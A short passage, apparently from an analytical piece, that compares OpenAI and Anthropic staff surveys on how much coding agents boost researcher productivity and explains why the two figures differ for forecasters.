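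OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means a team of 60 with the agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, so the agents are equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many staff. The labour uplift would be lower than that, because output grows less than proportionally with staff.

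That is far below the twelvefold uplift reported at Anthropic. The difference may reflect the surveys' wording as much as the companies, because OpenAI's researchers could have imagined falling back on older agents, while Anthropic's staff compared their work with having no AI. Neither survey measured the uplift itself, but a forecaster who started from OpenAI's would project much slower progress than one who started from Anthropic's.
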